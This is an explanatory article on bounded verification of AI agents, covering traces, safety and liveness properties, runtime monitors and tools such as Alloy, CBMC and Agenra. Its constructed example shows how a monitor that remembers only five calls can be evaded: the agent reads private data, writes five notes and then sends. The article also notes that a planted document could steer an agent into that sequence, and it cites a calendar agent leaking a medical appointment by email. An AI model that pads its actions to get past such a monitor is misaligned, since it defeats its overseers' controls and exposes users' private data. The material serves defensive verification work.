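# Bounded verification of AI agents: what checking finite interaction sequences guarantees and what it leaves unverified

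## Agents, traces and properties

Bounded verification checks a system by searching every sequence of steps that a formal description of the system allows, up to a stated limit on length or size. If the search finishes without finding a violation of a rule, the description allows no violation within that limit. The method grew out of model checking, a field that dates from the early 1980s and has been applied mostly in hardware design. More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model (a neural network that generates text) chooses actions such as reading a file, moving a meeting or sending an email. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what such agents may do, and found that model checking was the most common algorithmic basis.

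Bounded verification is of practical interest because agents can delete records or pay invoices, and some of these actions can't be undone. Testing covers only the runs someone tried, while a completed search covers every run that the system's description allows up to the limit, including runs nobody thought of. The search results apply to the real system only as well as the description fits it.

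### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and ordinary code, which alternate. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The code assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the code executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message, which ends the turn. Bolin notes that a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

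The language model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and other code acts on that text to access the file or the calendar. A developer can therefore put a check between the request and the action. The prompt is a poor record of earlier events because it grows with every call, and once it passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. A check that depends on earlier events should keep its own record.

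A *trace* is the complete record of one run, containing each action the agent takes and each result it receives, in order. For example, a scheduling agent might list tomorrow's events and receive two, move the second to the afternoon and receive a confirmation, then email the participants and receive another confirmation. This trace contains three actions and three results.

### Why one request produces different traces

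An agent given the same request twice may produce different traces. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference had to start with the language model. Six language models ran each of 19 tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The average number of distinct sequences of tool names over a task's ten runs ranged from 1.6 for the most consistent models to 3.3 for the least consistent, Llama 3.3 70B. Arguments varied more than the order of the tools. On scales where 1 means identical, the mean similarity between runs was 0.87 for the tool sequences and 0.69 for the arguments.

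Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed its task. This does not show that the variation is safe. An email tool takes the recipient as an argument, for example, so a variation could send a message to the wrong person. The language models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token. Runs still differ at that setting. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench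 Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues for an agent to resolve. One of their agents, at temperature zero, solved between 18.2 and 21.4 percent of the issues across ten repetitions with identical settings. They attribute such differences to floating-point precision, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimisation, the way servers batch requests, and the environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds other causes, including ambiguous task wording, tool errors, timeouts and changes in the configuration of a tool server.

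Each output becomes part of the next prompt, so the loop amplifies any difference between runs. Bjarnason and his colleagues found that runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. In Yagubyan's data, 60 percent of first divergences fell in the first two steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared ten random seeds and found that scores on single-turn tool calling stayed largely stable, while multi-turn scores deviated by up to about 3 percent. None of these studies was about safety violations, but their findings matter for safety testing because ten clean test runs cover at most ten distinct traces, and an eleventh run may produce a new one.

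### Why single-call checks are not enough

Checking each call on its own can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, update an event and send an email. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting at noon. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues about the change discloses the appointment. No attacker is involved, and every call is of a kind that the agent is meant to make, but the email carries information that the agent picked up earlier. A second language model could screen outgoing emails, but it would miss the leak whenever it failed to infer that an appointment title was sensitive,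 and it might block harmless messages too. A rule about the order of calls does not depend on that inference. Doshi and colleagues, who also used the Alloy analyser to search a formal model of their design, consider one conservative rule that refuses any email once the agent has listed events. It would have prevented this disclosure, but it would also block legitimate emails about changes, because the agent has to look at the calendar before sending them.

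### States, transitions and models

This made-up example has the same structure but is much simpler than any deployed agent. The agent has three tools: `read_private` reads private data, `note` writes a line in the agent's notes, and `send` sends a message to someone else. The rule is that the agent must not send anything after it has read private data. Schneider's computer-security paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) uses nearly the same rule ("No Send after FileRead") as its first illustration, intended for mobile code such as Java programs.

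A *state* is everything about the system at one moment that affects what can happen next or whether the rule still holds. If nothing restricts this agent's calls, one bit $r$ is enough to represent its state, with $r = 0$ until the agent reads private data and $r = 1$ afterwards. A *transition* is a single step from one state to the next. For example, executing `read_private` changes $r$ from 0 to 1, while `note` leaves $r$ unchanged. The *model* is the formal description that a checker searches, and it consists of the starting state and all possible transitions.

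This model contains nothing about the language model's training or habits. It allows any of the three calls to come next in every state, so it includes every order of calls that a language model could propose, whatever the prompt or the random draws. Dantas and colleagues describe a published system, AgentVerify, that does much the same thing. It treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine, meaning a component whose next answer the description leaves open. This approach also includes sequences that no language model is likely to propose, so a violation in the model may be one that would hardly ever happen in practice. The example also omits arguments and results, so a trace is only a list of tool names.

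A *counterexample* is a concrete trace of the model that violates the rule. Without a safeguard, the shortest one has two calls, `read_private` and then `send`. A developer can replay it step by step to see where things went wrong, which a verdict of "unsafe" alone would not show.

### Safety and liveness

Different kinds of rules about traces behave very differently under a finite search. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops as repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of executions that comply with a rule, and a program has the property if all its executions are in that set.

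A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Write $\sigma$ for an execution, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if and only if

$$\forall \sigma:\ \sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words, if an execution breaks the rule, some finite prefix of it has already broken the rule in a way that no continuation can undo. The constructed agent's rule fits this definition because once a trace contains a `read_private` and a later `send`, nothing the agent does afterwards can reverse the violation. Anyone who has the trace can also identify the offending call. (Alpern and Schneider use sequences of states; Schneider later remarked that sequences of actions work just as well.) Basin et al. (2012), who refine Schneider's account, classify history-based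 access control in general as a safety property.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Here the definition runs the other way: for every finite sequence $\alpha$ there must be a continuation that makes everything come right,

$$\forall \alpha\ \ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

An example for the calendar agent is the rule that everyone invited to a moved meeting eventually hears about it. If the agent has made a thousand calls since moving the meeting and has emailed nobody, it has still not broken the rule, because call 1,001 could be the email. No finite trace can refute the rule if the trace might continue.

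A small change in wording can turn a liveness property into a safety property, or the reverse. If the agent must notify everyone within ten further calls, rather than eventually, then a trace with ten further calls and no email violates the requirement, which makes it a safety property. Many requirements mix the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "change nothing else until everyone has been notified, and make sure everyone is notified" combines a safety property with a liveness property, and a finite trace can refute only the first.

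Some requirements, such as Schneider's example of information flow, are not properties of single traces. Whether an email reveals anything about a medical appointment depends on what the email would have contained if the appointment had been different, and a single trace does not record that. The constructed rule can be checked on a single trace because it forbids every message after a private read, even one that mentions only the new time of a meeting.

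### A monitor with a short memory

A *monitor* is code outside the language model that allows or refuses each proposed action before the surrounding code executes it. Schneider's version runs an automaton alongside the program. For the rule about sending, the automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for a send. If the program is about to take a step for which the automaton has no transition, the monitor terminates the program.

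He proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, because they observe only what has happened so far in a single run. A monitor for the calendar agent could refuse every other call until the emails have gone out, but it cannot make the language model write them. Some safety properties are also unenforceable. A deadline in seconds is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because stopping the agent does not stop time from passing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people may rely on AI systems, states the general restriction that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can decide only on information that it observes.

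Instead of terminating the whole run, a monitor may refuse the one call and let the agent try something else. Schneider points out that this milder response does not work for all enforceable rules. For instance, it fails when a rule sets a deadline in steps and every further step brings the violation closer. It works for the rule about sending, because the agent can always write a note.

The remaining design choice is how much the monitor remembers. Some safety properties need a record that grows with the run, but real monitors have finite storage. Schneider thought this was not a problem in practice, since the policies of real systems seem to need little storage. Dantas and colleagues report that the guarantees of runtime monitors for today's agents cover only single steps or short horizons. The constructed agent has a short-horizon monitor. It keeps a list $w$ of the last five executed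 calls, which starts empty, and its only rule is to refuse `send` if `read_private` is in $w$. When the monitor allows a call, the code executes the call and the monitor adds it to the end of $w$, dropping the oldest entry if there are now six. When the monitor refuses a call, the code does not execute it and the monitor does not record it, so repeating a refused `send` leaves $w$ unchanged.

Suppose the agent reads private data, writes a note and then proposes to send. The list holds `read_private` and `note`, so the monitor blocks the send. If the agent sends first and reads afterwards, the monitor correctly allows both calls, because the rule only forbids sending after reading private data.

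With the monitor in place, a state of the model is the pair $(r, w)$. There are $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364$ possible lists of up to five calls, so the model has at most 728 states, but its traces can be any length. The rule depends on $r$, but the monitor's decision depends only on $w$. Is the monitor safe, meaning that no trace of any length contains a `send` after a `read_private`?

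## What "no violation within the bound" means

A bounded check determines only whether the model can produce a violation in at most $k$ steps, where $k$ is the *bound*. For the constructed agent, each proposed call counts as a step, even if the monitor refuses it. The check finds no violation for $k = 6$ but finds one for $k = 7$.

### The formula

Bounded model checking dates from 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, expressed this kind of search as one logical formula. Model checkers of the time stored sets of states in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which often outgrew the computer's memory. Biere and his colleagues gave their formula to a satisfiability solver (SAT solver) instead, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. For a safety property, the formula is

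$$\mathrm{Init}(s_0)\ \wedge\ T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\dots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\ \wedge\ \bigl(\mathrm{Bad}(s_0)\vee\dots\vee\mathrm{Bad}(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The variables $s_0,\dots,s_k$ stand for the states along one run, so a run of $k$ steps has $k+1$ of them. $\mathrm{Init}(s_0)$ requires the run to begin in a starting state. Each $T(s_i,s_{i+1})$ requires the model to allow a step from one state to the next. The part in large brackets requires at least one of the states to be bad.

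For the constructed agent, $\mathrm{Init}(s)$ holds when $r = 0$ and the list $w$ is empty. $T(s,s')$ holds when proposing `read_private`, `note` or `send` in state $s$ leads to $s'$, given the monitor's decision. If the monitor refuses a `send`, then $s' = s$. $\mathrm{Bad}(s)$ holds when $r = 1$ and the newest entry in $w$ is `send`, which means that the last executed call was a `send` and an earlier one was a `read_private`.

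A solution assigns a concrete state to every variable, and those states form a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the model has no violating execution of $k$ steps or fewer, and this is the *bounded guarantee*. *Bounded Model Checking*, a later survey (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), gives a small example. Two processes share a resource, and each has a bit that is 1 while it uses the resource. The bits must never both be 1. The example adds a faulty step from 10 to 11 and sets $k = 2$, and the formula then has the solution 00, 10, 11. If there were no solution, the survey explains, the property would hold "up to the given bound".

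A solver can also run out of time or memory, which shows neither that a violation exists within the bound nor that none does. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C, exceeded a 600-second limit on a loop of 256 iterations, the size that the ML-KEM encryption standard requires. In a report that lists only violations, such a timeout would look like a proof. BMC-Agent, the system presented in *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), therefore records unresolved timeouts as "inconclusive". It does the same when the checker reports success but had no conditions to check.

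Tools differ in how they label a completed search that finds no counterexample. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to another verification tool, a bounded model checker reports TRUE only if the program's loops have finite bounds and the search covered them fully. If longer runs remain unchecked, the verdict is UNKNOWN. That is the right verdict on whether the program is safe at every length, but it doesn't show that the search finished, so a report should state the bound alongside the verdict.

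The formula describes runs of exactly $k$ steps and covers shorter runs only as the beginnings of longer ones. It can therefore miss violations if the model has a dead end, such as a state in which the surrounding code has shut the agent down. A run that breaks the rule at its third step and stops there is not a solution for $k = 7$, because it has no fourth step. Biere and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every state to have a successor. A modeller can meet this requirement by letting a stopped run repeat its last state, as Alpern and Schneider do in their definitions. Users also tend to start with a small bound and raise it step by step, so the first counterexample they find is one of the shortest.

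### Six calls and seven

With three tools there are $3^6 = 729$ sequences of six proposed calls, and none violates the rule. To break it, the agent has to execute `read_private` and then send something after the monitor has dropped that entry from $w$, which happens only after five newer calls. All five must be notes, because the monitor refuses every `send` while the entry is in $w$ and another `read_private` would restart the count. One read, five notes and one send make seven calls, so exactly one of the $3^7 = 2{,}187$ sequences of seven calls is a counterexample.

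| Step | Proposed call | Monitor | $r$ afterwards | $w$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_private` | allows | 1 | read |
| 2 | `note` | allows | 1 | read, note |
| 3 | `note` | allows | 1 | read, note, note |
| 4 | `note` | allows | 1 | read, note, note, note |
| 5 | `note` | allows | 1 | read, note, note, note, note |
| 6 | `note` | allows | 1 | note, note, note, note, note |
| 7 | `send` | allows | 1 | note, note, note, note, send |

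The check at $k = 6$ is complete and its result is correct, but the monitor is unsafe. A developer who stopped there would have a valid proof for sequences of up to six calls but would not know that a violation can occur on the seventh.

Random testing could find the same fault, but it could easily miss it. Suppose a tester runs 2,187 sequences of seven calls and picks every call uniformly at random. Some sequences will come up more than once and others not at all. The probability that the one violating sequence never comes up is

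$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2187}\right)^{2187}\approx 0.37.$$

The tester would need about 10,000 runs for a 99 percent chance of seeing it, whereas an exhaustive search tries each sequence once.

A language model does not choose tools uniformly, so the violating sequence can be much rarer in ordinary runs. If the model proposes `note` one time in twenty and divides its other proposals evenly between the other two tools, the sequence comes up about once in 14 million runs. But a document containing instructions to write five notes and then send a message could make the same sequence common. A low rate of violations in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about how often violations occur when an attacker has written part of the prompt.

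Developers usually test agents on chosen scenarios instead of random calls. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) compares four ways of generating such scenarios for regulated industries. The best covered 48.3 percent of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. Under the paper's proposed certificate, an agent earns approval if it passes at least 95 percent of its scenarios, whereas a single counterexample refutes a bounded guarantee. An advantage of testing over searching a model is that it can exercise the real language model and tools.

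### Searching without listing every sequence

Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, sequences of ten calls, even without counting different arguments. A computer that tried a million sequences per second would need about four months to try them all, and an eleventh call would raise that to about six and a half years.

One way around this is to merge sequences that lead to the same state. The same things can happen after each of them, so the checker needs to explore that state only once. In the constructed model, the agent can reach only 224 of the 728 possible states, 63 before it has read private data and 161 after. The checker therefore has at most 224 states to examine, even though there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 calls.

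Search order matters when a checker skips states it has already visited. If it follows one path to the end before trying the next, it may first reach a state at the last permitted step. If it then skips that state when a shorter path leads there, it misses the states that the shorter path could still reach within the bound. Exploring all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on, avoids this because the checker first reaches each state with as many steps left as possible. Merging also depends on a compact description of the state. If the state included the agent's whole prompt, which grows with every call, hardly any two sequences would lead to the same state.

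A SAT solver has another way to avoid listing every run. The formula contains one copy of $T$ per step, so it grows in proportion to $k$, while the number of runs it describes can grow exponentially. The solver fixes some variables, works out what follows and backs up when it reaches a contradiction, which can rule out many runs at once. For example, if the constructed agent first reads private data at its third call, that entry is still in $w$ at the seventh, so the monitor refuses any `send` there. The solver can reject all 324 such sequences of seven calls without checking their other calls.

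SAT solving can still take exponential time, according to the 2003 survey. In the 1999 paper's experiment on a 15-cell circuit, one solver took 1 second for $k = 5$ and 168 seconds for $k = 10$, while another took 27 and 1,992 seconds. The survey found that the method typically outperformed BDDs for bounds up to 60 to 80 steps. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but longer bounds still take more computation, and a single turn of a coding agent can contain hundreds of tool calls.

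Some of the checking time goes into rechecking the same component. If a program calls a function ten times and the function contains a loop of ten iterations, a direct search has a hundred copies of the loop body. Wang and colleagues check the function once against a *contract*, a specification of what the function requires and guarantees. At each call, they replace the function with any behaviour the contract permits. On an example of this size, the time fell from 42.0 to 1.8 seconds.

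### Limits other than length

A bound can restrict more than the number of steps. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, gives the example of a program that sorts lists. The user limits both the length of the list and the number of program steps, and the checker covers only runs within both limits. A model of an agent may have several such limits, and each can exclude violations that the others don't. The examples in this table are invented.

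| What the bound limits | Example | A violation outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Two agents | A third agent passes on data that the first two must not exchange |
| Queue depth | At most two waiting messages | A cancellation waits behind three other messages, and the agent pays before reading it |
| Data values | Amounts up to 5,000 | The agent breaks a rule that applies only above 10,000 |
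| Tool outcomes | Every call succeeds | The agent pays twice because the first confirmation never arrived |
| Scenarios | Five listed user requests | A sixth request combines two tasks that are safe separately |

The bounded guarantee covers only runs that stay within all the limits at once. A check of two agents for 20 steps and a check of five agents for four steps do not together cover five agents for 20 steps. Raising several limits together greatly increases the number of sequences to check. Two copies of the constructed agent, for instance, have six possible calls at each step instead of three, which gives 279,936 sequences of seven calls.

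Limits on data values can also make a result *vacuous*, meaning that the checker finds no violation only because the model permits no behaviour that the rule covers. For example, if the model contains no transfer above 5,000, it cannot violate a rule about transfers above 10,000, however badly the agent would handle them. A modeller can guard against this by having the checker search for a trace that includes a transfer above 10,000. If there is none, the lack of violations is not evidence that the agent would follow the rule.

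Tool outcomes are easy to overlook because the agent does not choose them. The bounded analysis in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents' permissions (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), rests on the explicit assumption that its models of tool results and human reviewers' actions include every execution its conclusions cover. *Agenra* also counts an attempted send against the agent's quota even if the mail tool fails, because the monitor may be unable to determine whether the message went out.

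### Runs that reach the bound

When a run would continue past the bound, a checker can either silently drop the rest or report that the run exceeds the bound. Without that report, the user cannot see that the search left something out.

*CBMC* (2023), a paper about a widely used bounded model checker for C, includes a program whose bug the checker misses with a loop bound of one and finds with a bound of two. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* gives a more extreme example for the same tool, in which a loop runs 10,000 times and the statement after it always fails. With a bound of five, the search never gets past the loop, so CBMC misses the failure even though it occurs in every run.

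CBMC addresses this with an *unwinding assertion*, which checks whether the loop could continue after the last copy of its body. If it could, CBMC reports a failed check, as it would for a bug. Otherwise, no run is longer than the bound, so the guarantee covers every run of that program, as Wang and colleagues explain for their own tool. The CProver manual also lists a warning that CBMC gives when a user sets a loop bound without these assertions.

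A third option, called partial loops, lets the search leave a loop early and continue with the code after it. CBMC would then find the failure after the 10,000 iterations even with a small bound, but some of its counterexamples may be runs that the real program cannot produce.

For an agent, the relevant loop alternates between the language model and the code. It usually has no fixed number of rounds, so an unwinding assertion would fail at every bound. The assertion would pass if the surrounding code stopped the agent after a set number of calls. For example, if the constructed agent's code ended every run after six proposals, the check at $k = 6$ would cover all its runs. The cap would have to apply to the whole run rather than restart with each user message. Some models without a cap have a *completeness threshold*, a bound large enough that finding no violation within it rules out violations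 at every length.

A bounded result also needs to state what the bound counts. The CProver manual warns that a loop with 100 iterations needs a CBMC limit of 101, because the program evaluates the loop condition once more before it leaves. The bound is similarly ambiguous when a monitor can refuse calls. If "six calls" means six executed calls, a run may also contain any number of refused ones. This makes no difference in the constructed model, because a refusal leaves the state unchanged. It would make a difference if the agent could learn from refusals, or if the monitor allowed a call after repeated attempts.

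### What the model assumes about the language model

The modeller also has to decide how the model represents the component that chooses the calls. One option is to encode it exactly. A small neural network consists of weighted sums and simple operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and a solver that handles arithmetic can represent all of these. If $N(s)$ is the network's choice in state $s$, the only permitted next state is

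$$s'=\mathrm{step}(s,N(s)).$$

The alternative is to allow every call in the set $A$ of available calls,

$$s'=\mathrm{step}(s,a)\quad\text{for some } a\in A,$$

which is what the constructed model does.

The two options can give opposite answers. Suppose a tiny network receives only the last executed call as input. It proposes `read_private` at the start, `note` after a read and `send` after a note. The monitor blocks the `send`, which leaves the state unchanged, so the network proposes `send` forever. With this network in the formula, there is no violation at seven calls or at any other length. The monitor is still faulty, but this network never triggers the fault. The proof does not apply to a replacement network. If the new network also receives the number of notes written so far, and writes five notes before it proposes `send`, the monitor allows the violation.

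An exact encoding of a language model would be enormous, because these networks have billions of weights and generate every call one token at a time. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more practical way to get a result about one particular language model. The tool prompts the language model with a description of each state to get an action, then adds only the states that this action can lead to. This keeps the model being checked small, because it leaves out states that the language model's actions would never reach.

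The method requires the language model to give the same output whenever it receives the same prompt, so the tool controls the random seeds and runs open-source models locally. Bjarnason and his colleagues saw differences between runs even at temperature zero, so this condition may be hard to meet with a model on someone else's servers. The method also covers only agents that choose each action from the current state alone, while most tool-using agents choose from a prompt that contains the whole conversation. Each result holds only for the model, prompt format and settings used in the check.

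Allowing any output avoids these conditions. Since the model includes every order of calls, a proof of safety does not depend on which calls the language model tends to make. The proof still holds if the developer installs a new language model, or if an attacker uses a malicious document to take control of the existing one. Shivakumar and colleagues say their monitor should likewise block forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them".

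Allowing the agent to make any call at any time can produce false alarms, which are traces that the language model would never propose. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for C functions. When they replace a function with every behaviour that its contract permits, the search misses no bug that a direct search would find at the same bound. If the contract is too loose, the search may also report violations that the real function would never cause, and "any call at any time" is the loosest possible contract for an agent. However, a developer can seldom be sure that the model would never propose a given trace, particularly when the agent reads text written by strangers. For the seven-call trace, it's easier to repair the monitor than to argue that no language model would write five notes in a row.

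The assumption covers only the language model's choice among the modelled calls. If the real agent has a fourth tool that can also send messages, a model with three tools omits that tool, no matter how the language model is allowed to use the other three.

### Liveness under a bound

Liveness properties need separate treatment, because a search that stops after $k$ steps leaves most runs unfinished. Luong Tuan and Sanyal use an example from banking: whenever a transaction exceeds \$10,000, the agent must eventually file a report on it. In temporal logic they write this as

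$$\Box\,(\text{amount}>10000\ \Rightarrow\ \Diamond\,\text{file\_ctr}),$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". They list the rule as a safety property, but by Alpern and Schneider's definitions it is a liveness property, since the agent can always file the report later.

Suppose the search reaches its bound of ten calls on a trace where the agent transferred \$12,000 at the third call and has not filed a report since. The checker cannot classify this trace as a violation or as compliant, because the agent might file the report at the eleventh call or never. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's runtime monitor has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for properties that cannot be decided from the events so far.

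Once the agent has finished, a missing report can count as a violation. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluate rules on the complete sequence, so a report that is missing at the end violates the rule. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls at run time, supports rules about what an agent must do before it declares itself done. "Do not finish while a large transfer is unreported" is a safety property because the agent breaks it at the moment it finishes, but an agent that never finishes complies even if it never files a report.

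A bounded search can still refute the original rule if the model contains a loop. Let $q(s)$ hold in every state in which a large transfer still awaits its report. Biere and colleagues observed in 1999 that a finite path describes an infinite run if its last state has a transition back to an earlier one. To look for such a run, the solver needs the formula

$$\mathrm{Init}(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\dots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge\bigvee_{l=0}^{k}\bigl(T(s_k,s_l)\wedge q(s_l)\wedge\dots\wedge q(s_k)\bigr).$$

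A solution is a path that leads into a loop in which the report stays outstanding throughout. The model can repeat the loop forever, so the finite counterexample describes an infinite run. The 1999 paper gives the example of a three-bit register that should eventually contain only zeros. A design error feeds in a 1 at every step instead of a 0. Once all the bits are 1, every step leads back to the same state, and the solver finds this loop with $k = 2$.

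A formal model that lets the language model produce any output almost always contains a loop of this kind. After the transfer, the agent can keep writing notes. If the state doesn't include the text of the notes, the state repeats while the report remains unfiled. The refutation is correct because nothing in the surrounding code makes the agent file the report. To prove the property, a developer must either assume that the language model will eventually file the report or have ordinary code file it.

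Hardware designers have the same problem. Biere and colleagues studied a circuit in which every request for a shared resource should eventually receive an acknowledgement. This is true only if no component delays forever, so they added that assumption for each component. When they removed several of the assumptions, both solvers immediately found a looping counterexample. With all the assumptions in place, they showed that there was no counterexample for $k = 5$ or $k = 10$, but reported that they could not verify the property completely.

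Some liveness properties do have bounded proofs. If every run of the model reaches the required event within $k$ steps, the event always happens, and the 2003 survey by Biere and colleagues gives a formula for testing whether every run does so. Such a proof could work for code that automatically files the report within two steps after a transfer, but not for a model that allows the language model to delay the report indefinitely.

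### Runtime monitors and agents that run model checkers

A runtime monitor applies formal rules to each call an agent makes in the current run, however long it lasts, while a bounded check applies such rules to all runs of the model up to the bound, usually before deployment. *LEANGUARD* (2026) is a monitor written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also prove theorems about their code. It admits each proposed call only if a formal policy allows it.

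The fault in the constructed agent is in the monitor's policy, which looks back over only five calls, although the rule covers the whole run. Proofs about the monitor's decisions would not reveal this fault, because the monitor applies its policy correctly at every step of the seven-call trace. The bounded check finds it because its model contains both the monitor and the full rule, so it can find a run in which the monitor allows what the rule forbids. An agent still needs the monitor after a successful check, because the monitor acts on real calls and keeps working beyond any bound.

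Bounded verification of agents is also different from using agents to verify software. In BMC-Agent, language models propose the conditions under which a C function is safe, and a bounded model checker tests those proposals. Sun and colleagues give the example of a function that reads four bytes from memory. The language model first proposes requiring a non-null pointer. The checker returns a counterexample in which the pointer leads to fewer than four readable bytes, the language model proposes a stricter condition, and the check succeeds. The result is a bounded guarantee about the C function. It does not cover what the language models do with their own tools, because their actions are not part of the model that the checker searches.

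## Bounded checks of one agent's tool use

Researchers use bounded checks on single agents for different purposes. Doshi and colleagues searched the design of their calendar agent for leaks, and Shivakumar and colleagues search for forbidden actions that an agent's permissions would allow. Two other projects check whether an audit log matches what an agent did, and whether agent tests match the rules they are based on. The models differ so much that "no violation found" supports a different claim in each case.

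### Labelled tools in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues wanted to guarantee that their calendar agent would not again put private details in an email, as it had with the medical appointment. They described the agent in Alloy, a modelling language with an analyser that searches for counterexamples. The model contains execution steps, tools and messages, each labelled for confidentiality and integrity. It also defines what each tool may receive. For example, `send_email` needs an address, title and content, and must not receive unrelated private information unless someone has declassified it.

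The analyser checked whether any trace satisfies `private_leak`, which is true when private data reaches a tool that is not authorised to receive it. With no policies in the model, the analyser quickly found counterexamples, such as private data in an external email. The researchers then added policies that require a user confirmation or a declassification at certain points, and the analyser found no more violations. The result is not vacuous, because the analyser still found safe traces, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without including private data.

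Doshi and colleagues state that the analyser explored bounded traces, but they don't give the bound, so a reader cannot tell how many steps, tools or messages the search covered. Their conclusion that violations "cannot occur with the given tools" is stronger than the search supports. It would hold only if longer traces could not contain a new kind of leak, and they give no argument for that.

The result also depends on correct labels. If a calendar tool labelled the title of the medical appointment as public, emailing it to colleagues would not be a leak in the model. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its outputs. They expect that a company could trust such labels on its own tools, but think tools from an open market would need something like certification. They had not yet built the code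 that would enforce the policies on real calls. Their result is a preliminary demonstration that a design can block leaks and still let the agent do its job.

### Searching with the monitor's own code

Shivakumar and colleagues check a monitor that already runs. Developers write its policy in the Agenra language, and compiled Lean code decides whether to allow each call. In the main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. It has six tools:

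- `Read` fetches the report.
- `Sanitize` selects the fields that may become public.
- `Lookup` fetches Alice's directory record.
- `Extract` takes the address from that record.
- `Other` reads untrusted content.
- `Send` sends an email.

A reviewer must also approve the exact message before the agent can send it.

The property requires that whenever the monitor allows a `Send`, the body comes from `Sanitize`, the recipient is Alice's address, the reviewer has approved the message, and the monitor has not allowed an earlier `Send`.

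To check this property, the analyser runs the same Lean functions that the monitor uses for real calls, with supplied results in place of the tools' outputs. This avoids a common source of error, which is relying on a separate description of the monitor that could be wrong or out of date. At each point, the analyser tries every call in the model, every way of filling its arguments with earlier results, every supplied outcome and every decision that the modelled reviewer could make. The bound $k$ limits the number of *events*, which are calls that the monitor allows and actions by the reviewer. If a tool fails on an allowed call, the analyser ends that branch of the search.

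Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $R$ the set of states that a completed search returns. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that

$$s\in R\iff \mathrm{Reach}^{\le k}(s_0,s),$$

where the right-hand side means that the supplied model can get from $s_0$ to $s$ in at most $k$ events. This equivalence gives two guarantees. The search misses no reachable state, so the bounded guarantee holds if $R$ contains no bad state. The search also adds no unreachable state, so every violation it reports is a genuine trace of the model.

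A trace that the model allows may still be impossible in practice, for example if the supplied results include one that the real tool never returns. The researchers therefore replay each reported violation on the tools. In their experiments, every trace that the analysers reported could be replayed. However, replay cannot reveal whether the supplied model omits a result that the real tool can return.

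### Verdicts and vacuous results

To detect vacuous results, Agenra's users describe useful states as well as bad ones. If the search finds a bad state, the analyser reports the trace that leads to it. Otherwise, it gives one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `BOUNDED_SAFE` | The search finished, found no bad state and found at least one useful state |
| `VACUOUS` | The search finished but found neither a bad state nor a useful one |
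| `UNSUPPORTED` | The policy or query uses something that the analyser cannot handle |
| `INCONCLUSIVE` | The search ran out of time or budget, or the analysis failed |

The report example shows why the useful state matters. The verdict is `VACUOUS` with bounds of four and five, and `BOUNDED_SAFE` with a bound of six. A delivery takes exactly six events: the calls to `Read`, `Sanitize`, `Lookup` and `Extract`, the reviewer's approval, and the `Send`. A search that stops after five events ends before the monitor could allow any message, so it provides no evidence about which messages the monitor would allow.

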